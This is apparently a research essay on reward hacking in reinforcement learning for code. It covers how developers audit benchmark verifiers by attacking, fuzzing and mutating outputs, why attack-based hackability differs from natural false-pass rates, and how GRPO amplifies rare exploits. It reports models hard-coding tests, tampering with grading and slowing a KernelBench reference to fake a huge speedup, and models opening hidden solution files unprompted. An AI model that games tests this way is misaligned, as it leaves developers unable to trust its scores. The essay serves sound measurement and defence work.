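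SWE-bench Pro V2 contains 642 software tasks that remained after a repair of an earlier benchmark, for which 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems. Rajan sampled 100 of these tasks and found hacks on 23. On another 35, the attacker had a passing patch, but Rajan could not determine whether it was wrong. The attacker could therefore hack at least 23% of the sampled tasks, and possibly as many as 58%.

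That is a high rate for a benchmark that had just been repaired, but most of the work addressed problems other than weak tests. According to Dan and colleagues, the team repaired or removed 480 tasks, and insufficient tests were the main defect in only 34 of them. More often, the instructions left out something the tests required, or the grading setup was faulty. The engineers dropped 33 of the tasks with weak tests and added a single check to the other, rather than writing new tests, so a weak test suite that nobody had noticed would have stayed as it was.

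The terminal benchmarks were much harder to hack. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 (3.2%) and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science (1.5%), and only when it could see the tests. Rajan also asked it to tamper with the grading system of Terminal-Bench 4.1, for instance by changing the file that holds the reward. This failed in all but one task, where it disabled part of a proof checker.

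The verifiers of Terminal-Bench 4.1 are probably much harder to hack than those in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, where even Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 83% of single attempts when it could read the verifier's code. Because that rate came from single attempts, a small search probably doesn't explain the 3% rate on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Differences between the attackers and between the confirmation rules are also unlikely to explain so large a drop.

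Rajan also tested the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks for longer. An agent based on Sonnet 5.5 had up to an hour per task to work out how the verifier behaved, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It could not read the tests or tamper with the grading. It finished 61 tasks and hacked none.

### Fuzzing a verifier with templates

Developers can search for exploits without a language model. Software engineers often test a program by fuzzing it, feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs and looking for misbehaviour. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to verifiers. A script fills in templates to produce answers that should earn no reward, such as a program that hard-codes the visible tests or one that prints the expected result without returning it. The verifier being tested and a stricter one then check every answer. If only the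 stricter one rejects an answer, the developer has found a likely exploit and can see which check is missing.

Ray tested a deliberately faulty verifier and a strict one on wrong programs for short Python tasks. Over ten rounds of 100 programs each, the faulty verifier accepted an average of 55.7% and the strict one accepted none. In a second trial, the faulty verifier accepted all 16 wrong programs for four small tasks.

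Ray built both the bugs in the verifier and the pool of wrong programs by hand, so these figures are not natural false-pass rates, even though each is a share of wrong programs that pass. About half of the accepted programs depended on a single bug, which made the verifier accept printed text as an answer. The rate would therefore rise or fall with the number of templates of that kind in the pool. The 55.7% describes this pool, not how often a model's mistakes would pass or how many real tasks are hackable.

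The same caution applies to how quickly the search succeeded. Ray's search found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for answers to mathematics problems and in 98 of 100 for structured requests to software tools, and it always found one within four. In the main experiment, the faulty verifier for tool requests accepted about 87% of wrong answers. At that rate, two wrong answers drawn at random would include an exploit about 98% of the time, so the searcher would need no skill to succeed that quickly.

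Fuzzing is more informative when people actually use the verifier being tested. Ray sent 60 wrong mathematics answers to math-verify, an open-source checker, and it accepted ten. All ten contained the right number somewhere in the text but did not present it as the final answer in the format that Ray required. A developer who cares only whether the number appears might not call this a fault. But a single plainly wrong answer that the verifier accepts is enough to prove a flaw, and the developer can rerun the same templates with little effort after every change. Fuzzing cannot rule out flaws that no template covers.

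### Corrupting the reference's own outputs

Grader mutation starts from a correct answer and damages it. Rajan used this method on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the verifiers check scientific results, such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps, and not the code that produced them. A script made the reference solution's outputs wrong in known ways by scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows, inserting invalid values or cutting off the end. It made 780 corrupted outputs for 40 tasks and submitted each one to the task's real verifier. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) similarly corrupt individual output files to test a benchmark's verifiers.

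In Rajan's experiment, 5 of the 40 verifiers (12.5%) were too loose. Four accepted numbers that were further off than they should have allowed, and the fifth accepted a table full of invalid values because it checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in one column. The other 35 accepted nothing that was clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. The one-shot attackers had hacked none of the five tasks with loose verifiers, and the agent with an hour per task had also failed to hack the four it finished.

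The attackers probably missed these flaws because they were looking for ways to avoid the work. A verifier with too wide a margin doesn't help much with that, since the attacker still needs an approximately correct answer. The script started with the correct answer and could test how far it could change that answer before the verifier rejected it. One verifier accepted a map after the script had multiplied all its values by 1.34. An agent that had no idea how to compute the map could not easily exploit this, but one that made an honest attempt and overestimated by a third could receive full reward without knowing its answer was wrong.

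## Why the two estimates can differ by orders of magnitude

A count of accidental passes is an average over what the policy usually writes. A deliberate search asks whether an attacker can find any wrong program that the tests accept. For a given task, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes program y, and let e(y) be 1 if y is wrong and the tests accept it, and 0 otherwise. Then:

```
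wrong passes per rollout  =  sum over all programs y of π(y) · e(y)
hackable in principle     =  yes, if e(y) = 1 for at least one y
```

The natural false-pass rate is the probability that the policy writes a wrong program that passes, divided by the probability that it writes a wrong program. Dividing by the probability of a pass instead gives the false-pass share. Whether the task is hackable doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities, so an exploit counts the same whether the policy writes it in half of its rollouts or once in a billion.

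### An exploit that appears once in a million rollouts

A policy's propensity for an exploit is the probability that it produces that exploit in one rollout. Suppose that on each of 100 tasks, the policy only ever writes one wrong program that the tests accept, and its propensity for that program is one in a million. A good attacker who can see the tests finds an exploit on every task and reports that 100% of the tasks are hackable, but only 0.0001% of ordinary rollouts contain an exploit. Both figures are correct, even though they differ by a factor of a million.

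The chance of seeing at least one exploit in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ:

| Rollouts | Expected exploits | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.000016 | 0.0016% |
| 1,600 (16 per task) | 0.0016 | 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 786,432 | 0.79 | 54% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Sixteen samples per task would almost certainly contain no exploits. But one of Li and colleagues' training runs, described earlier, had 786,432 rollouts, and a run of that size would more likely than not produce at least one exploit, even if training never changed the policy.

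In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind without trying to trick the models. They gave 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% got at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so the difference between the two models appeared only with repeated sampling.

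Some of this increase may be due to mistakes by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would flag 63% of the requests. An audit that counts a task as hackable after a single success has the same weakness, so the more attempts it makes, the more carefully it must confirm each exploit.

### Counting tasks or counting programs

Sometimes the estimates differ largely because their units differ. Attacks usually measure the share of tasks that can be hacked, while counts of accidental passes measure the share of programs that pass wrongly. Rajan measured both on DeepSWE 1.1, a software benchmark with hand-written tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked 112 tasks and hacked nine (8.0%). Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches by five of the highest-scoring models on the public leaderboard, and a model review flagged 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The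 rate from the attack is nine times as high.

However, the 1,344 patches covered 103 tasks, and the 12 wrong ones were for eight of those tasks. Counted by task, the leaderboard models passed with a wrong patch on 7.8% of tasks, almost the same as the attacker's 8.0%. Tasks had about 13 passing patches each on average, and on the eight affected tasks an average of only 1.5 were confirmed wrong. Most patches were fine even on tasks whose tests were known to be weak. Rajan wrote new tests for those eight tasks and ran them on all 437 passing patches that any leaderboard model had submitted for them. Only 31 (7.1%) failed, including 19 that nobody has reviewed.

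The two percentages are similar, but they probably describe entirely different tasks. Rajan restricted the leaderboard check to tasks "not already fixed or excluded", without naming the ones left out. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to Epoch AI, and the attack covered the 112 whose reference solution passes the tests. Removing the nine hacked tasks from those 112 leaves exactly 103, the number in the leaderboard check. Rajan had also sent the benchmark's developers a fix for each hacked task, so those are almost certainly the nine missing from the check.

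If the leaderboard check skipped the nine tasks that the attacker hacked, then the attacker had failed on all eight tasks where leading models passed with wrong patches. At least 17 of the 112 tasks (15%) would then accept a wrong program, and a developer who repaired only the nine hacked tasks would miss the other eight. We also couldn't tell how often ordinary attempts went wrong on the nine hacked tasks.

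The close match between 8.0% and 7.8% is partly luck. For each task, the attacker made two attempts and the leaderboard supplied about 13 passing patches. A larger sample of either would probably have exposed more tasks. The share of wrong patches is also uncertain. Two screening models both flagged 47 patches as wrong, but the final review confirmed only 12, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. If all 15 undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be 2.0%.

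### The attacker's intent

The two estimates can differ because an attacker is trying to cheat and a policy usually isn't. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, compares the same models with and without a request to cheat. The group fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

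A developer who used each model to attack the tasks would have reached the same estimate for both, even though one cheated unprompted more than five times as often as the other. Both models had already been trained on exploits, and the problem descriptions contained hints about how to cheat, so their unprompted rates are probably higher than an ordinary policy's. But the difference between the models shows that no fixed factor converts an attacker's success rate into a policy's propensity to cheat.

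Propensity can be high even without such training if the exploit is obvious. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to the workspace of 89 terminal tasks, and logged every time a model opened the files. When given no instructions about cheating, GPT-5.6-Sol opened them on 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 on 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7%.

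A general warning not to solve the task in unintended ways reduced this rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2. Gemini's rate rose to 59.8%, but each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the rise could be chance. These figures count opened files, not false passes, and a model that read the tests may still have written a correct program. Still, they show that an attacker's intent matters much less when the policy comes across a shortcut during its normal work.

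### Information the policy lacks

An attacker may also have information that the policy lacks. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics processors. The verifier checks a program's output, then calculates the speedup by dividing the reference solution's running time by the program's.

One attacker that could read the verifier's code found that it could also increase its measured speedup by slowing the reference solution down. Its program searched the computer's memory for the reference solution and altered it to perform useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers that could read the verifier used this exploit successfully twice on the task, while those that could not read it never did in 49 attempts.

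Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write the exploit without the code by guessing how the verifier calculates the speedup. Zero successes in 49 attempts is also compatible with a success rate as high as 6%. Even so, if models trying to cheat rarely or never think of this exploit, a policy that is only trying to write fast code will probably write it far less often.

A count of hackable tasks can hide this difference. On another KernelBench task with the same verifier, 76% of attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded without access to the code. Attackers with and without access would both mark that task as hackable, even if access revealed another exploit that attackers without it would never have tried. To learn what a policy might do, a developer needs to know which exploits the attackers found and what information each one required.

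### Search budget and small samples

An attacker's attempts are much more concentrated on exploits than ordinary rollouts are. If an exploit appears in one in a million ordinary rollouts and an attacker has an even chance of finding it in a single attempt, it takes about 693,000 ordinary rollouts to have the same chance of seeing it.

A larger budget also affects the two estimates differently. More rollouts make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, while more attacks can raise the number of tasks hacked at least once but never lower it. That number rose when Rajan repeated the attack on the 49 bug-fixing tasks.

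When a sample contains no exploits, we can still calculate the highest plausible propensity. If the propensity is p, the chance that n rollouts contain no exploits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A propensity of about 0.3% is therefore still plausible after a thousand clean rollouts. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. For 16 rollouts it gives 19%, while the exact limit is 17%.

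A developer would need about three million rollouts without an exploit to bring the limit down to one in a million. In the example of 100 tasks, a sample of 100,000 rollouts would contain no exploit about nine times in ten. The limit would then be 0.003%, which is thirty times the true propensity.

The limit also applies only to the mix of tasks in the sample. A thousand clean rollouts spread evenly over 100 tasks show that the average propensity is probably below 0.3%. But each task has had only ten rollouts, so the limit for any one task is 26%, and a single badly flawed task could easily go unnoticed.

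Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. For code, the equivalent question is what share of false passes the stricter check would catch. If it would miss half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

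### When ordinary attempts reveal more than attacks

If an attacker found every exploit, the share of tasks it hacked would be at least as large as the share of all rollouts that are false passes, provided every task has the same number of rollouts and both estimates use the same definition of a wrong program. For example, if 8% of tasks were hackable, false passes could make up at most 8% of all rollouts, even if every rollout on those tasks was a false pass. But real attackers miss exploits, so the measured share of hackable tasks can be lower than the share of rollouts that are false passes.

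On DeepSWE, the false-pass rate reported by Yao and colleagues is more than twice the share of tasks that Rajan's attacker hacked, 19.9% against 8.0%. Yao and colleagues used TestJack, an audit that checks each passing attempt against the task's requirements, and judged 1,240 of 6,236 attempts to be false passes. The total includes attempts that failed the tests. Unless the attempts were spread very unevenly across tasks, there must be many tasks where the tests accept programs that TestJack classified as wrong but the attacker found no exploit.

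TestJack's broader definition of a wrong program probably explains much of this reversal, but not all of it, because Rajan's own rule identified eight tasks that the attacker had apparently missed.

As with the loose scientific verifiers, attackers looking for shortcuts tend to miss false passes that come from honest mistakes. One DeepSWE task requires a way to replace every second or third element of an array, or to assign elements in reverse order. A patch that Yao and colleagues examined copies the new values into the array one at a time. This works if the new values come from a separate array, as they do in all the tests. But if someone assigns an array's own values back to it in reverse order, the patch overwrites some values before copying them. An attacker would have little reason to write this program because it is nearly a complete solution.

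Rajan found a similar mistake among runs from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard. The task was to write a program that draws random numbers from a given probability distribution. The submitted program was wrong for skewed distributions, but the verifier tested it only on the standard normal distribution, which is symmetric.

A weak model can even appear good at exploiting tests because it makes so many mistakes. EleutherAI included inadequate tests as one kind of exploit. Qwen 3 4B was too weak to find many of the other kinds, but it had a high success rate on this one because its honest programs often mishandled unusual inputs. A stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes and be better at finding exploits deliberately, so the two estimates could move in opposite directions as models improve.

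### Estimating rare outputs without millions of samples

Finding an exploit does not show how often the policy would write it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about attempts to provoke harmful behaviour in general. Statistical methods can estimate some of these small probabilities with far fewer samples than ordinary counting requires.

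One approach uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with a few hundred prompts and calculate the probability p that each one produces a specified unwanted output. If the exact text of the output is known, they can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of text, without drawing any samples. They then convert each probability to a score, which is higher for more probable outputs:

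```
score = -log(-log p)
```

Let S be the fraction of prompts whose score exceeds a given value. For many distributions, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

```
log S = a · score + b
```

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in their sample. To forecast the highest probability among a larger number of prompts, n, they find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, by setting S to 1/n, and convert it back to a probability:

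```
score(n) = -(log n + b) / a
p(n)     = exp(-exp(-score(n)))
```

We can apply this to code by treating each task as a prompt and a specified exploit as the unwanted output. Suppose a developer measures 1,000 tasks and finds that the policy's propensity to use the exploit is at least one in a million on the top 1% of them and at least one in 10,000 on the top 0.1%. A straight line through these two points implies that −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of tasks. The highest propensity would then be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 tasks and about 1 in 60 among 100,000. A small sample in which the exploit looks negligible can therefore contain evidence that it will be common on a few tasks in a larger set.

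When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The method's forecast of reward hacking depends on only ten measurements, so an unusual sample can change it considerably. The larger set of tasks must also resemble the smaller one, and the developer must specify the exploit in advance. The most important limit is that the method extrapolates to more tasks while assuming the model stays the same, so it does not account for how training changes the model.

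Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output on a single prompt. Researchers alter the model so that it produces the output more often, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

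Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For their simplest events, such as whether particular pieces of text appear in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when the probability was below one in ten million, even counting the training of the altered model. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples each on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The largest model tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, and these results don't show how well the method would work on a large coding agent.

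Importance sampling will also usually underestimate an exploit's probability if the altered model produces only the easiest version of it, because the samples will rarely include the others. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related failure in methods that search for inputs that trigger a rare output. For the rarest outputs, these methods often find no such input and return an estimate of zero. A developer estimating the total probability of reward hacking faces the same difficulty, since the altered model must produce every kind of exploit that contributes substantially to it, including kinds that no attacker has found.

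## How reinforcement learning makes a rare flaw common

An exploit that appears once in 10,000 rollouts does little harm unless training makes it more common. How quickly that can happen depends on the update rule, which reinforces a pass on a hard task much more strongly than a pass on an easy one.

### The size of one reward

GRPO, the update rule introduced earlier, samples a group of rollouts for each task and converts each reward into an advantage. This number determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout. The usual formula compares each reward with the rest of its group:

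```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
```

When every reward is 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on q, the share of the group that passes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives sqrt((1 − q)/q) for a rollout that passes. Software that estimates the standard deviation by dividing by n − 1 gives slightly smaller values. For groups of eight, they are:

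```
rollout that passes:   sqrt(7(1 - q) / (8q))
rollout that fails:   -sqrt(7q / (8(1 - q)))
```

If only one rollout in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each of the others gets −0.35. If five pass, each of the five gets about 0.7. A program is therefore reinforced more than three times as strongly when it is the only one to pass as when it is one of five.

A lone pass gets an advantage of 2.5 whether it is a correct solution or an exploit. A large advantage makes sense for a correct solution to a hard problem, since the policy should learn as much as possible from a rare success. But passes are most often false on hard tasks, so GRPO gives its largest advantages to the passes that are most likely to be wrong.

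On easier tasks, training reinforces the exploit less, but still as much as it reinforces the correct programs. If four correct programs and one answer table pass in a group of eight, all five get 0.7.

The effect is stronger in larger groups. A lone pass gets an advantage of about 3.8 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Some variants of GRPO reduce the effect. Gupta and Joshi describe one, Dr. GRPO, that does not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a lone pass then gets 2.3 times the advantage that each pass gets when five pass, compared with 3.4 times under standard GRPO.

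### Competition with correct programs

An exploit can stay rare during training if correct programs also pass the task. Mroueh analyses an idealised version of GRPO in which every update finds the best possible policy, subject to a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In this version, training multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a task by the same factor. Suppose that 20% of attempts at a task are correct and 0.01% are answer tables. Correct programs remain 2,000 times as common as tables throughout training, so tables make up only 0.05% of attempts even when no failing programs are left.

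*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models small, gradual updates instead, and its result is even less favourable to a rare exploit. Among the accepted answers to a task, the one that starts out most common grows fastest and eventually displaces the rest.

However, both models describe only one task at a time. A policy uses the same parameters for every task, so a reward on one task can change its behaviour on others. An exploit can become more common on hard tasks, where the policy rarely finds a correct program, and then spread to tasks that the policy could have solved. Some exploits spread much more easily than others because they work on more tasks. An answer table works on any task with visible tests, whereas failing to handle duplicates helps on very few. This may be why, in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), rare hard-coding came to dominate training while more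 common mistakes did not.

### The wait and the growth

A policy cannot earn reward for an exploit it never produces, so an exploit with a propensity of exactly zero never becomes more common. If the propensity is above zero, training can reinforce the exploit only after the policy first produces it by chance. With a propensity of p and N rollouts per training step on tasks where the exploit works, this takes 1/(Np) steps on average.

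With 1,024 rollouts per update, as in Li and colleagues' runs, an exploit that works on every task and appears once in 10,000 rollouts would take about ten updates on average to turn up. One that appears once in a million would take about 980. If either exploit worked on only one task in a hundred, it would take a hundred times as long.

We can use Rad and colleagues' equations to estimate how the exploit grows after that. Consider tasks on which the exploit is the only thing the verifier accepts. Its propensity then changes at the following rate, where k depends on the learning rate:

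```
change in p per step = k · p^1.5 · (1 - p)^1.5
```

While p is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the growth depends on p^1.5. This is the product of three effects:

- The policy must produce the exploit before the update can reward it, which contributes a factor of p.
- A given push multiplies a small probability by a roughly fixed amount, so the absolute gain is also proportional to p.
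- GRPO gives rarer passes a larger advantage, which contributes a factor of 1/sqrt(p).

The growth therefore speeds up as it proceeds, with each doubling taking about 70% as long as the one before. Solving the equation gives the time that the exploit needs to reach half of all rollouts:

```
steps from p to 50% = 2(1 - 2p) / (k · sqrt(p(1 - p)))
                    ≈ 2 / (k · sqrt(p))     when p is small
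```

An exploit that starts a hundred times rarer takes ten times as long to become common. One that starts at 0.01% spends 90% of that time below 1%. Someone who reads a few dozen rollouts at each step would see almost no examples of it for most of the run, and then see it rise rapidly.

The formula underestimates how long a very rare exploit takes to become common, because it describes the average behaviour of very large groups. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.5, however rare the pass. When p is far below one in eight, growth therefore depends on p², and the time the exploit takes to spread is proportional to 1/p. The formula also assumes that the exploit contributes a little to every update, even before the policy has produced it. For a rare exploit, the wait for its first appearance has to be calculated separately.

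### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

So far we have assumed that the verifier accepts the exploit every time. A verifier error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, as when a faulty machine flips one result in ten. It is systematic if its probability also depends on the task or on something in the answer. Systematic errors are the only ones a policy can learn to cause, which it does by producing whatever triggers them.

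Rad and colleagues show that when a verifier's errors are random, the direction of training depends on J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, correct answers become more common and the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. The errors only slow training, roughly doubling the time it takes when J = 0.5. If J is negative, the model gets worse. In training runs on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the direction changed at J = 0, as predicted.

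A slower run still produces a worse model if the developer stops at the planned step. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in these experiments scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that reinforcement learning can tolerate considerable random error in test results. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on MBPP. In their main experiment, they picked groups of rollouts at random and inverted every test result in them. Average performance late in training stayed within one percentage point of the runs without added noise at every noise rate tested up to 20%, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% noise the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss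 of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting a group's results turns every advantage into its negative. With 20% noise, the inverted groups cancel the push from another 20%, which leaves 60% of the original push on average. Inverting the results of individual rollouts did more harm, because it changes how rollouts rank within their group. At a 10% rate, the best validation score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were inverted and 0.900 without noise, although only two runs used the per-rollout noise.

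These results provide little evidence about incomplete tests. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the policy returned to a problem, so a wrong program that passed once would usually fail the next time. They acknowledge that these errors do not represent the persistent blind spots of a real verifier.

Another of their experiments comes closer. They replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. When a 4-billion-parameter model was the judge, its scores for the policy kept rising while performance on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, performance on the real tests peaked at 0.871. They did only one run with each judge, and the experiment did not establish whether the policy had learned to exploit the weaker judge.

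### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors directly by building them into an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract several decimal numbers. Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and used four rollouts per question.

Because every question had one known answer, they could track true accuracy alongside the faulty reward. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on new questions, with one attempt per question. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

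| Verifier error during training | Qwen | OLMo | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal training |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
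| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends close to its normal level. This label fits OLMo only loosely when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, because the model still ended 13 points behind. In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops well short of normal. In a collapse, it falls, here to almost zero.

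Systematic rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. For example, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected every answer in English. The models also learned to produce false passes, which did more harm. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, so almost all the rollouts in a group got the same reward and the model had little left to learn from.

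When the collapse began, the false-pass rate was very low because few wrong answers contained "python". A check of ordinary attempts would have found the verifier nearly perfect. But an answer containing the word always passed, while other answers passed only about a fifth of the time. If all questions were equally hard, all three other rollouts in its group would fail together about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and the answer with "python" would be the only one to pass.

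The update also favoured everything else in that answer. The models learned to write something that looked like Python code and make up its output, instead of doing the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced correct answers. When the word was "Certainly", they kept doing the arithmetic and put the word in front.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take all the outputs that contain a trigger and average the advantages those outputs would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are correct more often than the others in their groups. To test whether this predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo many times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

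| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tended to accompany correct working led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. Phrases that accompanied worse answers led to a collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rare, they tended to disappear, because the policy got more reward by getting the sum right. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the collapsed model repeated the prompt endlessly without answering.

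The two measurements explain these cases better than the false-pass rate does, though the explanation is incomplete. Every phrase tested appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs before training, so "rare" here means about one output in twenty. The word "python" caused a collapse from a very low initial false-pass rate, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that rare harmful triggers die out. Egashira and colleagues note that single words followed the pattern less consistently than phrases.

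In two further experiments, the initial false-pass rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, instead of both, halves the range of wrong answers that pass and so lowers the initial rate, but it led to worse final accuracy, probably because the models learned to guess consistently high or low. In the other experiment, the researchers gave the "python" verifier to a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training and learned normally.

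The effect also depends on how consistently the verifier makes the error. When it accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error at all. A deterministic test suite makes the same error 100% of the time, which is the most dangerous case. But not every systematic error grows, and Zhang saw no growth in the false passes on MBPP.

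The main results held across three repetitions and, in a shorter run, for a 32-billion-parameter model, but they come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers invented. In code, an answer table probably resembles the "python" trigger, because it replaces the work of solving the problem. A program that fails to handle duplicates is closer to the near misses, because it solves most of the problem.

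### Planting words of known rarity

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests more directly how starting frequency affects growth. The company, which provides tools for reinforcement learning, asked a model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step. The last column of the table is our prediction from the growth formula, with k chosen to match the result for "forgotten".

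| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps to reach 50% | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 62 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 88 |

The formula matches the general pattern, with errors of up to about 50%. A simpler model, in which the odds of using the word rise by the same factor at every step, predicts only 29 steps for "Tuesday". Rare words took much longer than that, but they still spread.

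This experiment was very small, with a model of only 1 billion parameters and a toy writing task. The starting frequencies of the rarest words are uncertain. The smallest sample that could produce all six percentages is 640 stories. In a sample of that size, "Tuesday" would have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times, and the true frequency of "Tuesday" could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

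Prime Intellect concludes that any hack can grow, however rare it is, and that rarity only slows the growth. That is true in principle for any propensity above zero, but a word that appears once in 640 stories is still fairly common. If we extend the growth formula from "Tuesday" to a word that appears once in a million stories, it predicts about 4,000 steps. At 128 stories per step, however, the policy would need about 7,800 steps on average to write the word even once, and many training runs would end before then.

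The company also varied how hard it was to earn reward honestly. It asked the model for short texts that met several stated requirements, such as using no commas, and secretly rewarded the word "silver" as well. When the model had to meet every requirement to earn the honest part of the reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" reached half of the texts in 38 steps. When it had to meet only the easiest requirement, it always succeeded, and "silver" reached half of the texts in 47 steps. When it received partial credit for seven requirements, it could keep improving, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach the same share. The word spread fastest when the model could not increase the honest part of its reward, because the task was too hard or because the model had already mastered it.

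### Evidence from code

The Countdown-Code experiments varied the initial propensity to hack and kept the verifier the same. In this artificial environment, the policy can edit both the arithmetic puzzle and the test. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models in it, and only two, both from the Qwen family, learned to hack.

They then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The models still hardly ever hacked when reinforcement learning began. But two models that had previously resisted hacking, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, later hacked in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate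 stayed near zero.

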